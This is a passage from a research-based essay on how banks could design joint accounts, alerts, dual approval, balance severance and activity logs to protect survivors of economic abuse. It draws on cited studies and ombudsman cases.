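Sometimes the person keeping a secret is the one accused of abuse. In one of the complaints that Bhattacharya and colleagues studied, a wife hid a credit card's statements for three years. The bank's fraud department declined to help the complainant, whose lawyer advised asking for the missing statements. Safe mode might have made the wife's deception easier.

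Some abusers set up email redirects to intercept messages from a partner's bank. Some kept secret bank accounts, which in most of these complaints were used to run up debt and take out risky loans. This does not mean that most secret accounts are harmful, because a survivor who quietly saves enough to leave has no reason to complain to a regulator about it.

Still, the case shows why a bank cannot grant every request for privacy. Bank employees in the workshop pointed out that a bank has a duty to both holders of a joint product. Since both are liable for a joint overdraft, each needs to know about it in time to dispute a payment or stop the borrowing. Hiding one partner's activity to protect them from surveillance can leave the other with an unexpected debt, and the bank often does not know which partner is the abuser.

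One possible rule is that a person may hide what is theirs alone, but not a debt the other partner must pay. A survivor could hide savings in her own name, but neither partner could hide a joint overdraft. Under this rule, the complainant would have had a right to see every card statement if the card was in the complainant's name or in both names.

That right alone would not have gotten the statements to the complainant, because a bank can follow the rule and still send everything to an email address that the other spouse controls. The bank would also need to check, before the debt grew, that the contact details belonged to the person who owed the money.

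The rule is also least useful to some of the people who most need privacy. A partner who has only a joint account could hide almost nothing, even though an abuser could hide all his personal accounts under the same rule.

Deciding what belongs to one person alone is also hard. Suppose a survivor moves £300 from the joint account to her own. If the bank goes by the name on the account, the money becomes private as soon as it arrives, even if the transfer has left her partner liable for an overdraft. An abuser could hide the family's savings in the same way, and the bank's records of the two transfers might look identical. Under the same rule, a loan in one partner's name would be private, although the repayments might use up the rent money.

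The rule would work better if banks showed each joint account holder the amount and date of a payment and who made it, but not the shop or its location. They would know what they owed without seeing where their partner had been. Hiding these details would also make fraud harder to recognise, and an abuser could take advantage of this to conceal gambling losses. One bank employee told Royal and colleagues that many customers want more detail about their payments, so some would resent losing it.

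### For everyone, or only for survivors?

To switch on a protection, a survivor must first know that she needs it. Starling Bank says only 16% of people recognise their experiences as economic abuse, though it gives no source. One survivor in the workshop said she had no idea she was being coerced. If the bank offered safe mode only to customers who had reported abuse, an abuser who found it on a partner's phone would also learn that she had asked for help.

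The Parliament of Australia's *Safety by design and industry wide options for reform* notes that financial companies have traditionally designed products for people in healthy relationships. It includes a submission from the Centre for Women's Economic Safety, an Australian organisation that wants banks to design products so that the burden of safety never falls solely on the user. A default can mean that a setting is available to everyone, or that it starts switched on for everyone. Separate logins should be on from the start, because they inconvenience most couples little and nobody has to explain why they asked for one. Safe mode makes more sense as a button that every customer has, though most won't use it. Payment messages should stay visible until the customer hides them, since most just say what a payment is for.

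A default can also expose people. Australia's Financial Rights Legal Centre opposed a government proposal to opt joint account holders into data sharing automatically, arguing that it would undermine their right to consent, according to Money Management's *Govt should rescind joint accounts opt-in*. A survivor would have had to find the setting and turn it off, which might have alerted the abuser.

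A joint account could reasonably hide a payment's precise location by default, because a co-owner seldom needs it to know what they owe. The person who made the payment could still see it. This would give only partial protection, since the name of a village shop can reveal the location just as well.

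## Who should be told when access changes?

Hiding a payment's location helps little if the abuser can sign in as his partner. He may add his own fingerprint to her phone, or replace her phone number on the account with one he controls. An access change is any change to who can enter, see or control an account, and a notice gives the person affected a chance to object. These changes matter most:

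- A new fingerprint or face on her phone: he can open the phone and any app that accepts it.
- A new device or passkey: he can sign in from somewhere else. A passkey is a secret key, stored on a phone or computer, that takes the place of a password.
- A new phone number or email address: he receives her one-time codes, password reset links and future alerts.
- A new authorised user: he can spend on credit that she has to repay.
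- A newly linked app or digital wallet: he can follow her balance in another app, or pay with her card from his own phone.
- A changed alert setting: he can do any of the above without her hearing of it.

Some abusers in the clinic records that Bellini studied added a survivor's card to the digital wallets on their own phones, so they could spend her money while the card stayed in her purse. One survivor found out about a purchase of hundreds of dollars when a shop in a part of the city she does not visit emailed her the receipt. If a bank tells the cardholder when someone adds her card to a digital wallet, she can object before that person spends anything.

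### A new fingerprint on the phone

Bellini and colleagues audited 17 payment apps on iPhones and Android phones. When someone registered a new fingerprint, none of the apps warned the user or signed them out. Most apps asked for a fingerprint or some other check before sending money, but an abuser who had registered his own fingerprint could pass that check.

All 13 banking apps signed the user out and stopped accepting fingerprints, so an abuser without the password could get no further. In four of them (American Express, Chase, PNC and TD Bank), the user saw only that fingerprint or face login was currently unavailable, which she might put down to a fault or scheduled maintenance. She may then type her password and switch fingerprint login back on while the abuser's fingerprint is still on the phone. Even a clear on-screen warning can fail, because the next person to open the app may be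 the abuser.

The audit ended in January 2023, and later tests suggest that phones and computers still do little to warn their owners. Daffalla, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Abusability Analysis*, added fingerprints to devices running macOS, Windows and Android. All three required the device's password or PIN first, which a partner often knows, but none clearly notified the owner afterwards. The new fingerprint gave lasting access to accounts protected by passkeys on the device, even if the owner later changed the device's password. To remove it, she would typically have to delete every stored fingerprint and register her own again. The researchers did not run this test on iPhones, and none of the ten web services they tested was a bank, so their results do not show whether payment apps have since added a warning.

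Companies do better at announcing changes to their own records than changes made on a customer's phone. When the same researchers checked six services between February and April 2024, Google, PayPal, Target and Amazon emailed the customer each time someone added a passkey, while CVS and Porkbun, which sells web addresses, did not. Only Google consistently sent an email when someone removed a passkey, although an abuser can remove a survivor's passkey to lock her out. PayPal was also among the payment apps that had given no warning of a new fingerprint, probably because customers register passkeys with PayPal but store fingerprints on the phone.

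### Alerts that reach the wrong person

A company can send all the right alerts and still fail to reach the survivor. In the complaints that Bhattacharya and colleagues studied, an ex-boyfriend who sent himself $10,000 from a stolen phone could first turn off its notifications, because whoever held the phone controlled the alerts. When an abuser had registered his own number for both holders of a joint account, the bank could truthfully say it had notified both, even though the alerts went to his number.

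An alert can also reach the right phone while someone else is looking at it. A professional told Bellini and colleagues about an abuser who learned of his partner's birthday money by seeing a payment alert on her phone. A warning about his fingerprint on the phone might have saved the money.

Some abusers use security alerts to harass survivors. Survivors in Bellini's records received repeated alerts about attempts to get into their accounts, which let abusers frighten them without contacting them directly. The number and wording of the messages wore down their mental health. A bank could report failed attempts in one daily message, as long as it still reported a successful change immediately.

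### Alerts that people cannot act on

Even a survivor who reads the alert in private may not know what to do about it. In a laboratory study for *Maybe there's only one passkey?*, Daffalla, Myers and colleagues asked 31 people to investigate staged break-ins on Google, LinkedIn and PayPal. An attacker who had briefly known the password had added his own passkey, and the participants had to find it and shut him out. Nobody fully secured an account without help, although 14 participants considered themselves highly skilled with technology and seven were consultants from the Clinic to End Tech Abuse.

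The alerts did not reliably help participants notice or remove a new passkey. PayPal's email announced the passkey, but the removal link was in small text at the bottom, and some participants missed it. LinkedIn emailed only a six-digit code, without mentioning passkeys. Google's email had a prominent button, but it opened a security check that left out passkeys, so many people completed the check and wrongly believed the account was safe. Other participants assumed that changing the password would cancel the passkey. Nine suspected the emails were phishing.

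The participants used test accounts and had no partner to fear, so the study does not provide a failure rate for survivors. They also had a researcher beside them to nudge them when they got stuck, which a survivor at home would not have. Earlier research that Daffalla and colleagues review found that people often dismissed vague login alerts as false alarms and grew tired of frequent ones.

### What a bank should send, and to whom

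These failures suggest five rules for banks and payment companies. They are inferences from the cases, and none of these studies tested them.

The bank should notify the people a change affects, rather than just sending a notice to the account. For a joint account, it should hold separate contact details for each partner and confirm them with that partner. If a survivor adds a new phone to her own login, the bank should tell only her, since a message to her partner would reveal that she has another phone. If someone adds an authorised user to a joint credit account, the bank should tell both partners, because both may have to repay what that user spends.

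When someone changes the phone number or email address on an account, the notice should go to the old one as well as the new one. Otherwise an abuser who replaces his partner's number with his own will be the only person notified. The notice should not include the new number, because the person who changed it may be a survivor trying to keep it private. Notifying the old number doesn't help if the abuser's number was on the account from the start, so the bank also has to check the contact details when the account opens.

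The person making the change must not be able to silence the notice. Turning off alerts should trigger an alert, preferably through a channel that does not depend on the phone in use. The banking apps in the audit delivered alerts by app, email or text message, and a thief with one unlocked phone may be able to read all three. A customer could choose a backup channel in advance, such as an email account she never opens on her phone or a letter to a safe address.

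Some changes should also take effect only after a delay, because a notice is of little use once the money is gone. If turning off alerts had put large payments on hold for 24 hours, the complainant whose phone was stolen might have had time to stop the $10,000 transfer. The delay would inconvenience a customer who has just lost a phone and needs a new number working that day, but staff could shorten it for someone who passes a stronger identity check.

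Finally, the text on a locked screen should reveal as little as possible. "Open your banking app to read a message" is enough. Once the customer has signed in, the bank can explain the change in plain words:

> Someone added a fingerprint to this phone on Tuesday at 11.40 pm. Your fingerprint login is off until you decide what to do.

The message should direct the recipient to the setting that controls that change, which the emails in the passkey study often did not do. It should be usable without a link, since two of the clinic's consultants advised against clicking links in such emails even when the sender is genuine. Bellini also warns against harsh colours and security jargon, which can frighten someone who has already been through trauma.

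The bank should be careful about describing the device or its location as familiar. Daffalla and colleagues found that simple tricks could change the browser, device or location that many services displayed beside a passkey. An abuser who lives with his partner doesn't need a trick, because his login will come from her home.

Keeping an alert's text minimal doesn't protect an account whose existence is secret, because the bank's name on the screen is enough to expose it. The customer needs to be able to keep that bank's messages off her phone entirely. The bank could let her move alerts to another contact point it has verified, but not turn them off, so that an abuser can't use this option to silence them.

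### When a survivor removes an abuser's access

The same rules can endanger a survivor who is taking back control. A woman might discover that her ex-partner put his phone number on her account a year ago. When she replaces it with her own, the bank follows the rule about old contact details and texts him about the change. He now knows that she found his number, and she fears how he will react.

The bank cannot simply let customers skip the message to the old number, since an abuser taking over an account would skip it too, and both changes look the same in the bank's software. A reasonable compromise is to send the message after any ordinary online change, but let trained staff withhold it once they have spoken to the customer alone and confirmed her identity with a check her partner could not pass. Some abusers will still get past these checks, and the compromise will not help a survivor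 who is not ready to tell her bank about the abuse.

She should at least know what will happen before she confirms the change. The bank could show her who will receive a message, when, and what it will contain, and let her cancel. According to Bhattacharya and colleagues, Apple's Safety Check similarly describes the possible consequences of resetting access, including that other people may notice.

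Not notifying the abuser may only delay the problem, because he will find out when his login fails. Four of the seven clinic consultants in the study by Daffalla and colleagues therefore suggested discussing safety with the client before removing the passkey. One described two options, removing the passkey or documenting it and dealing with it later. Among the 24 participants from outside the clinic, only one raised a safety concern about removing passkeys, which was partly that the friend might be locked out. In 30 of the 59 investigations, participants removed the owner's passkey along with the attacker's.

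A button marked "This wasn't me" should not cut off a partner's access with a single tap. It could let the user save the details, remove the access or speak to a person. If she chooses to remove her partner, the change should take effect immediately, since a 24-hour delay would give him time to empty the account. An abuser could also use immediate removal to disconnect her phone and lock her out. She would then need a notice sent to contact details he had not changed, and a quick way to regain access through the bank's staff.

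### More alerts and trusted contacts

Ten of the 12 professionals whom Bellini and colleagues interviewed wanted more monitoring and notifications. One professional thought an alert had to be "blaring on your phone in front of you" or it would get lost. But alerts can also help an abuser, as in one of the fictional cases the professionals discussed, where a man adds his thumbprint to his girlfriend's phone, has her bank alerts sent to his own number and criticises her spending.

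Advocates in the same interviews were wary of giving survivors more technology to manage, especially when banking or payment apps were already a main source of harm. This concern applies most to frequent alerts about purchases and logins, which tire the survivor and give an abuser more to read. The case for announcing a new phone number or authorised user is much stronger than the case for more alerts in general, because these changes are rare and the survivor may have no other way to learn of them in time.

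Another proposal was to adapt the "trusted contact", which some companies already use to protect older customers, for survivors. One financial planner's firm asks every new client to name one and later reminds those who have not. The consumer lawyer doubted that survivors have a contact free of the abuser's influence, and warned that survivors probably do not want a call from the bank that puts them at risk. Bellini and colleagues add that the contact may be the abuser or someone who helps him, which could increase his control.

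Many customers would name a spouse as their trusted contact, perhaps years before the abuse began. If the bank automatically copied that person on notices of access changes, the abuser would learn of every change a survivor made to protect herself. A trusted contact should therefore receive nothing by default. The bank should also ask about the choice in private and let the customer replace the contact without telling the old one. Since an abuser with her password could replace her sister with his brother, the bank should treat a new trusted contact as an access change and notify her. It should also let her decline to name anyone and turn off reminders to do so, because she may have nobody safe to name.

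## Should both partners have to approve a transfer?

On most joint accounts, one partner can empty the account without the other's agreement, so an alert may reach a survivor only after the money is gone. According to the Banking Ombudsman Scheme, which handles complaints about New Zealand banks, a bank records the account's signing rule in a document called a mandate. An "either" rule lets one holder move money alone, while a "both" rule bars the bank from paying until the second holder agrees. "Either" is a common default, and Bank Australia's *Divorce and separation* says the bank can change it to "both" if customers prefer.

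### Four signing rules

A bank could also set a rule between the two. Suppose a couple has £2,474 in a joint account, as in an illustration from Royal and colleagues' workshop. The table compares four rules for that account when one partner is abusive.

| Signing rule | He tries to drain the account | He refuses consent | He forces her to approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either partner alone | He can take all £2,474. | He has no veto, but he can take the money before she does. | He needs no approval. |
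| Both, for every payment | He can take nothing without her. | He can block food, rent and the cost of leaving. | He has a reason to pressure her over every payment. |
| Both, above £500 | He can take it in smaller amounts, unless the bank adds them up. | He can block a large payment, such as the deposit on a flat. | He has to pressure her only over large payments. |
| Each alone up to a personal share of £1,237, both beyond it | He can take £1,237. | He cannot block her share, but he can block anything beyond it. | He can make her approve a larger transfer, or hand over her share after she withdraws it. |

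All this assumes that he cannot give her approval himself. If he has added his fingerprint to her phone, he can request a payment on his phone and approve it on hers, and she has no more protection than under the first rule.

A New Zealand case shows why a bank may hesitate to require both signatures for everything. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Customer opened joint account, allowing acquaintance to make big withdrawal* (2025) describes how Caleb, whose marriage had recently broken down, opened a joint account with an acquaintance, Zion, at Zion's urging. Caleb paid in $145,000 later that day, and Zion soon moved $135,000 to his own account.

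Caleb thought the account should have been "two-to-sign", requiring both men to approve withdrawals. He believed that a bank employee had asked Zion about this while Caleb was out of the room, and that Zion had said no. The bank could not find the mandate. But the men had told staff that the account was for everyday living expenses, so the ombudsman scheme considered a two-to-sign rule impractical. Caleb accepted the bank's apology and $1,600 for its delays and the missing mandate.

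The scheme's objection applies to requiring both partners to approve every payment, but much less to requiring it only above a threshold. With a $1,000 threshold, either man could have bought groceries alone, but the $135,000 transfer would have needed Caleb's approval. Letting each man withdraw an equal share on his own would have protected Caleb less, because Zion could still have taken $72,500 of Caleb's money.

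Whichever rule a couple chooses, the bank's software has to enforce it. In the British case *DRN-5907886*, decided by the Financial Ombudsman Service, Santander let one account holder withdraw money alone even though both had signed a form requiring two signatures. In New Zealand, a man who had a gambling problem and one of his sisters asked a bank for an account he could use only with a sister's agreement. The bank made him the owner and his two sisters the signatories. He later moved the $120,000 to his own account and spent $25,000 of it. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme says a bank is generally responsible for losses from payments that break the account mandate, but a survivor who needs the money this week cannot wait for a complaint to succeed.

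### When one partner says no

Requiring both partners to approve a transfer gives each a veto, which an abuser can use to keep the other short of money. Banks often create such a veto when a couple falls out. The Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA) expects a bank that learns of a dispute to change the account to "both to sign", which preserves the money until the holders or a court decide how to divide it. Many British banks' terms allow something similar.

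In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4730583*, a man reported that a relative had taken a large part of their joint balance in April 2020. Santander then required both of them to authorise any payment. That stopped the relative from taking more, but the man was no longer in contact with the relative, so he could not withdraw anything either. Four years later, the rest of the money was still in the account, and he was using his own money to pay for the storage unit it was meant to cover. The ombudsman found that Santander had followed its terms.

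A joint owner who contributed no money can also block a transfer. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank failed to explain implications of adding customer's son* (2026) concerns Lei, an 84-year-old woman with limited English who wanted her son's help with banking. The bank made him a joint owner of her accounts, including a $500,000 term deposit from the sale of her property. When she later asked to move the remaining $250,000 into her own name, he objected and the bank held the money. The scheme found no evidence that staff had met Lei alone or explained joint ownership to her. It recommended that the bank pay her $10,000, the most the scheme could award for stress and inconvenience, but she might still have to go to court to regain control of her savings.

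Neither case involved a couple, but a partner could use the same veto. Three remedies could make it less harmful.

The couple could exempt household bills from joint approval when they open the account, since an abuser has little reason to agree to this once he controls the rent. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's guide to joint accounts describes a precedent in which, if all the holders agree, regular automatic payments can continue while the bank stops other access. The bank would need to check who receives the money and cap each bill at roughly its usual amount. Otherwise, an abuser could list a friend as the landlord or raise a £60 phone bill to £600.

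Exempting bills from approval would not help a survivor with a new expense, such as a solicitor or a deposit on a flat. For these payments, the bank could limit how long the other partner has to decide. At P&N Bank in Australia, a payment from a two-to-sign account can stay "pending approval" for up to 14 days. Whether a limit helps depends on what happens when it expires. If the payment fails, an abuser can block it by ignoring the request. If it goes through automatically, he can request a payment himself and hide his partner's phone until the time runs out.

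The request should therefore go to a trained member of staff when the time runs out, or sooner if the need is urgent. The reviewer could ask what the money is for, pay a landlord or school directly, and keep the payment within the applicant's share, without having to decide who owns the whole balance. This would take up bank staff's time, and an abuser might persuade the reviewer that his partner was the one misusing the account.

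None of these remedies hides the request from the partner. If a survivor asks him to approve a £1,500 payment to a letting agent, he learns that she is planning to leave. A personal share would let her pay £1,237 of it without his approval, though he may still see the payment on the statement. She should therefore be able to request a staff review without asking him first.

### An approval given under threat

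An app cannot tell whether someone approved a transfer out of fear, but staff sometimes can. The Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA) expects staff who see warning signs of financial abuse to speak to the customer alone before approving a withdrawal. It considers a private conversation essential because few people can answer honestly in front of the person pressuring them. Staff also have to ask for that conversation tactfully, since an abuser who realises what staff suspect may punish the customer.

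One idea from the workshop would allow payments over a certain amount only if both account holders were in the same room. This would stop an abuser in another city from making a large transfer alone, but a survivor who had moved out would have to meet him to make a large payment with her own money. If they still lived together, he could pressure her in person to approve a transfer.

A private chance to cancel might help a coerced partner more. The bank could hold every large transfer for 24 hours after both partners approved it and let either of them cancel. She could press "Approve" while her abuser watched, then cancel from work. The cancellation notice would have to hide who had cancelled, and he would probably still suspect her. The delay wouldn't help if he kept her phone for the whole 24 hours.

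Forced approval can also make it harder to recover the money. If a transfer needs only one signature, the survivor can show that her partner made it, but dual approval gives the bank a record that she agreed. A bank that requires both partners to approve should therefore not treat the second approval as proof of free consent if she later reports coercion.

### The workshop's proposal

The workshop's priority proposal for joint accounts combines approval of larger withdrawals with a way to divide the money. Requiring approval is a form of positive friction, a delay or extra step added on purpose to prevent harm. The proposal's illustration sets the transfer and withdrawal limits at 50% of the balance each. Either holder could ask to change a limit, but both would have to agree individually before the change took effect.

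The proposal would change the account's terms so that the bank could treat the holders as tenants in common, a term from home ownership for people who each own a distinct share. One holder alone could then request severance, which divides the joint balance into separate shares. In the illustration, either holder can press a "sever now" button at any time, and the bank immediately moves half of the £2,474 balance, £1,237, to each person's own linked account. The illustration also shows £206 a month beside each share, which would spread the money over about six months, but Royal and colleagues do not explain when that would apply.

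The written proposal is narrower than the button. It would let banks split the balance "in cases of abuse", which suggests that a survivor would have to tell the bank about the abuse and staff would have to believe her. A button that works at any time would spare her that conversation, but an abuser could also use it.

Two people in an earlier trial had also suggested settings that neither party could change alone. Barros Pena, Kursar and colleagues (2021), in *Pick Someone Who Can Kick Your Ass*, gave 14 people with mental health conditions an app called Toucan for 90 days. It texted a chosen "ally" when, for example, the user's balance fell below a set amount or their daily spending exceeded a set limit. The ally could not see the account or move money. But users could change these thresholds without telling the ally, and one participant said this made the app easy to manipulate. She wanted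 both people to agree on the settings and lock them with a password each, while leaving the user free to spend.

Barros Pena and colleagues note that the usual ways of letting someone else into an account give either full access or none. They argue for arrangements in which both people share and negotiate control. Their participants had chosen people they trusted and could drop them at any time, so the trial provides little evidence about negotiating with an abuser. The workshop's similar idea is not wholly independent support, because Kursar had founded the company that made the app and Barros Pena later helped run the workshop.

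Suppose transfers above a certain threshold need both partners' approval, and so does any change to the threshold. In an abusive relationship, this stops the abuser from raising a sensible threshold alone. But if he talked his partner into a threshold of £5,000 when they opened the account, she cannot lower it alone either. Letting either partner lower the threshold would fix this, but he could then set it at £1 and veto her groceries. A bank could let either partner lower it as far as a fixed minimum, perhaps £200 a week each, and require both to agree to raise it.

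A tighter limit should also take effect as soon as one partner asks for it. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's decision *DRN-4107469*, a man in a dispute with his ex-partner asked Santander to change their savings account from "either to sign" to "both to sign". While the bank was processing his request, she moved around £75,000 out of the account and eventually into her own. The ombudsman said Santander should have prevented this. The man was offered £200, but the ombudsman would not order a refund because a court was better placed to decide whose money it was.

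### Why limits must count the total

A limit of half the balance doesn't preserve half the money for the other partner if the bank recalculates the limit after each transfer. Starting with £2,474, an abuser could take £1,237, then £618.50, then £309.25, then about £155 and finally about £77. Each transfer would be within the limit, and together they would leave about £77.

A fixed threshold has a similar gap. If only transfers of £500 or more need approval, one partner could empty the £2,474 account without the other's approval by making four transfers of £499 and one of £478.

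The limit therefore has to cover the total each partner takes over a period. Suppose each may take half the money in any 30 days, and the bank adds recent withdrawals back to the balance before working out that half. He takes £1,237, leaving £1,237. When he tries to take more, the bank calculates his half from the original £2,474, so the second transfer needs her approval because he has already reached his limit.

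The limit should count what he has taken in the 30 days before each new transfer. If it restarted on the first of the month, he could take £1,237 late on 31 January and another £618.50 just after midnight. Even a rolling limit only delays him, because he can take half of whatever remains once his first withdrawal is more than 30 days old. The survivor whose husband emptied the joint account every Friday, including the bill money, would have had a few weeks to move her half.

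A running tally that never resets would protect the abused partner for longer. The bank would credit half of every deposit to each partner and deduct whatever that partner took out. It would have to charge household bills to both halves, or the abuser could spend his half on himself and leave the rent to come out of hers. This would be close to having two separate accounts, which would be simpler.

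Adding up small payments also brings ordinary spending under the rule. If one partner pays £150 a week for food and petrol, a £500 limit over 30 days would require the other's approval before the end of the month. The bank could set a higher total or leave out spending in supermarkets, though an abuser could buy gift cards there. It would also have to count cash withdrawals and card purchases, because an abuser whose transfer is blocked may withdraw cash instead.

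### Is half a fair share?

Equal severance helps some survivors more than others. A woman might have no income because her partner will not let her work. He earned the whole £2,474, and under the usual rule he could move all of it before she opened the app. Severance would give her £1,237, perhaps enough for a few weeks away. But the split happens only once, and he can have his next salary paid into an account in his own name. He could also sever first, the day before the rent is due, so that the payment fails.

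Another survivor in the workshop said hers was the only income going into the joint account, which paid the mortgage. If the £2,474 is all her wages, her abuser gets £1,237 of them when the account is severed. She would still lose less than if he took everything, but she would keep more by moving her wages out before either of them severed the account. If the joint account stayed open afterwards, he could wait for her next payday and sever again. The bank should therefore redirect each partner's pay to that partner's own account as soon as either of them severs.

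An abuser could also transfer £1,237, which the limit allows, and then use the button to sever the account and receive half of what is left. He would end up with £1,855.50 and his partner with £618.50. If the bank counted his transfer as part of his share, she would get the remaining £1,237.

Dividing the money according to who paid it in would help a woman whose wages fund the account, but it would give nothing to a woman whose partner keeps her out of work. It would also reward an abuser who made his partner pay for all the food and childcare from her own account while his salary built up in the joint one. Tenants in common can own unequal shares of a home, so a couple could in principle agree on a different split of the account, but an abuser might dictate it.

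British banks do not usually look at who paid the money into a joint account. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-1979518*, a man had added his partner to an account that had been his alone for years, and she later withdrew £5,900. The ombudsman said that both owned and controlled all the money equally, whatever its source. The Service took the same view in *DRN-6311356*, where most of the money was said to be one spouse's pension. Splitting the money equally would depart less from this position than letting a bank judge how much each partner deserves.

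Splitting the balance in half is a workable default if the split is provisional. A bank could immediately release a smaller equal sum to each partner, such as £600, and hold the remaining £1,274 until the couple agreed or a court decided. A woman with no income would then have less money to leave with, but a woman whose wages filled the account would have less to recover. For small balances, splitting the whole amount immediately is probably better, because going to court over £1,237 could cost more than that.

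### Couples who can already choose dual approval

Some banks already let both account holders approve transactions in an app or online. National Australia Bank's *Set up payment approvals for online payments and transfers* describes a service in which one person creates a payment and one or two people approve it. The service is available for any personal or business account, and the bank suggests it for joint accounts. Great Southern Bank, also Australian, gives the example of a couple in which one partner sets up a new bill payment and the bank asks the other to approve or reject it. In Britain, Secure Trust Bank requires the other holder to approve a joint-account transaction requested in its app, and United Trust Bank's *How do I check or reject an action on my joint account?* describes a similar process online.

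These services may not have been designed with abuse in mind. Westpac's *How do joint accounts and payment approvals work in digital banking?* describes approval by a second person as a feature for clubs, charities and businesses in New Zealand. NAB lets customers choose a single approver, so an abuser could take that role and leave his partner able to create payments but not approve them. The list of payments that need approval includes transfers and bills but does not mention card purchases or cash withdrawals. Customers can change the approvers only by filling in a form at a branch or with their banker, which makes a secret change harder but also slows down a survivor who needs one.

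None of these banks reports how many couples use the service, how often one partner refuses a payment, or whether couples who use it lose less money. In *Financial Abuse* (2024), its submission to the Australian parliamentary inquiry, the complaints authority AFCA asked financial firms to test and measure safeguards and share the results.

### Friction for other couples

Banks object that most couples would gain nothing from the extra step. One bank employee told Royal and colleagues that friction could do more harm than good to a customer in a healthy relationship, and another said banks were "constantly trying to remove friction". BankWAW, an Australian bank, told the parliamentary inquiry that slowing payments conflicts with customers' expectation of fast service.

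According to the Parliament of Australia, Jasmine Opdam of Redfern Legal Centre asked the same inquiry what harm it would do if people had to wait another 60 seconds, or five minutes, for a loan. Her argument is persuasive for loans, which few people need within a minute. It is weaker for joint transfers, because a partner on a night shift or a long flight may take hours to answer, and the couple could lose a flat or miss a bill in the meantime.

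Royal and colleagues reply that the objection depends on every account having to work the same way for everyone. An app could offer different approval settings, as some already offer gambling blocks. This answers the complaint about inconvenience, but if dual approval is optional, the survivor has to ask for it. On an existing joint account, the bank may also need her partner's agreement to change the signing rule.

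The best time to ask a couple about joint approval is when they open the account. For every new joint account, the bank could require both partners to approve transfers above a threshold that most couples would rarely reach. It could exempt regular bills and ask each partner separately before removing the requirement. Couples who share one income and often move large sums would find it a nuisance, but they could agree to turn it off.

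A bank could test joint approval on some of its new accounts and compare them with the rest. It would need to count late payments, requests that one partner refused, and the money that stayed in the account. It would also need to ask survivors what happened at home. Bank employees in the workshop worried that friction might anger an abuser. From its figures alone, the bank would count a blocked transfer as a success even if he punished his partner for blocking it.

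## What should the account log record, and who may read it?

When a couple disagree about a transfer, the bank holds most of the evidence. Its systems may show which login and phone were used to move the money, and whether anyone had just turned off the alerts. An activity log would put this information in one list, which a survivor could use to support a complaint. An abuser with her password could also use it to track her.

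### Authorised payments and demands for proof

Banks class a disputed payment as authorised if the customer made or agreed to it, and as unauthorised if somebody else made it without permission. In the complaints that Bhattacharya and colleagues studied, calling a payment unauthorised triggered a fraud investigation, while calling it authorised could mean that the bank did nothing. When an ex-boyfriend sent himself $10,000, the company refused a refund on the basis of the couple's earlier payments. A log entry showing that someone had turned off the alerts before the transfer would have given the company a reason to reconsider.

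Debts raise the same problem. A survivor in the workshop run by Royal and colleagues told her bank that she owed money because of economic abuse. Staff asked how that could be when all the debt was in her name.

Many complainants had to supply proof themselves. One, whose ex-wife kept taking out credit in the complainant's name, disputed accounts with all three American credit bureaus and was told "we need proof". Companies rarely accepted screenshots or transcripts. They often had better documents in their own files, but some would not release them without proof of the abuse, which one complainant called a "vicious cycle". Another complainant received statements for an account an abuser had opened, but the file was locked and the company would not provide the password.

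A bank can check its own records before it asks a customer for documents she cannot get, even though it has some reason to be careful. Employees in the workshop said that some banks avoid publicising the help they can give because customers might lie about abuse to escape a debt. A bank also has to avoid sending statements to an impostor.

### What customers can see now

In *Inconsistent, Incomplete, and Insecure*, Bhattacharya, Daffalla and colleagues tested whether an account's owner could spot an intruder. They opened accounts on 100 popular web services, then signed in from a second device. Twenty-nine services offered no log or notification of access. Another ten showed only the time of each login, or nothing useful. The researchers left out services that required a credit card or social security number to sign up, which probably excluded most banks.

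Some banks show logins. BMO, a Canadian bank, displays the customer's last sign-in, and BCSTH, an association of women's shelters in British Columbia, advises survivors to take screenshots of any they did not make. The *Conversation Guide*, written for frontline workers in Canada, suggests comparing the time and place of each login with the survivor's own schedule. This can expose an ex-partner in another city, but it is much less useful against someone who picks up the survivor's phone in the next room. If the bank shows only the last sign-in, a suspicious one also disappears from view after the next login.

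### Two entries for one transfer

A useful entry would record four things:

- The person: whose login the bank accepted, and whether it checked a password, a fingerprint or the answers to security questions.
- The device or channel: a registered phone, a web browser, a linked app, a phone call or a branch visit.
- The time, to the minute.
- The change: the setting before and after, such as an alert number ending in 118 that became one ending in 902.

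Suppose Nadia and Mark Reed share an account, and £1,800 goes from it to an account in Mark's name. A log that names only the account might contain this entry:

> 14 May, 2.12 am. Joint account ending 4471: £1,800 sent to M. Reed.

This proves that the money left, when it left and where it went. It does not show which of them sent it. A more detailed log might contain this:

> At 2.12 am on 14 May, £1,800 was sent from the joint account ending 4471 to M. Reed. The transfer was made through Nadia's login, by fingerprint, on her registered phone. Nadia's transfer alerts had been turned off at 2.09 am. Fingerprint login had been switched back on at 11.40 pm on 13 May, after the fingerprints stored on the phone changed.

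The second entry proves that someone used Nadia's login on her phone and had turned off her alerts three minutes earlier, but not that the person was Nadia. In one of the workshop's illustrated scenes, a man unlocks his sleeping partner's phone with her finger and then adds his own fingerprint for next time. If Mark did the same, the bank would see a successful fingerprint check under Nadia's name. The entry should therefore say "Nadia's login", because staff who read only "Nadia" might assume she made the payment.

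In this example, the order of events is stronger evidence than the name. New fingerprints, silenced alerts and a large transfer within three hours are a good reason to investigate, but they are not conclusive. Nadia might have re-registered her own finger and turned off the alerts to avoid being woken.

Even if Nadia did press the button, the log entry would not show that she consented, because Mark might have been standing over her. She could add a private, dated note the next morning saying that she had not agreed. The note would prove only what she said at the time, but it may be more convincing than an account she first gives a year later. The bank would have to store the note where Mark could not find it using her phone, and must not treat the absence of a note as consent.

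The device named in an entry can be wrong too. In the survey of 100 services, 61 displayed a device or location, and the researchers could falsify it on 41 of them. *Account Security Interfaces*, an earlier study of four major services by Daffalla, Bohuk and colleagues, showed that an attacker could falsify the details of a login or hide it entirely.

This is difficult partly because a website that could reliably recognise every device could also track its users. *Encrypted Access Logging for Online Accounts* (Ortega Pérez, Daffalla and Ristenpart) proposes encrypted records that would identify devices to the account's owner without letting the service track them. That design could miss some logins, so *Trace* (Gerhart, Ortega Pérez and Ristenpart, 2026) develops a version that keeps a complete list. Banks have a simpler option for their own apps. They already know who their customers are,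 so they can register each phone and log the registration instead of relying on the device details the phone sends.

### A guided safety check

A long log is hard to read, especially for someone who is frightened. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that some financial apps had screens for reviewing logins and permissions but did not always guide customers through them. Apple's Safety Check guides iPhone users through a similar review.

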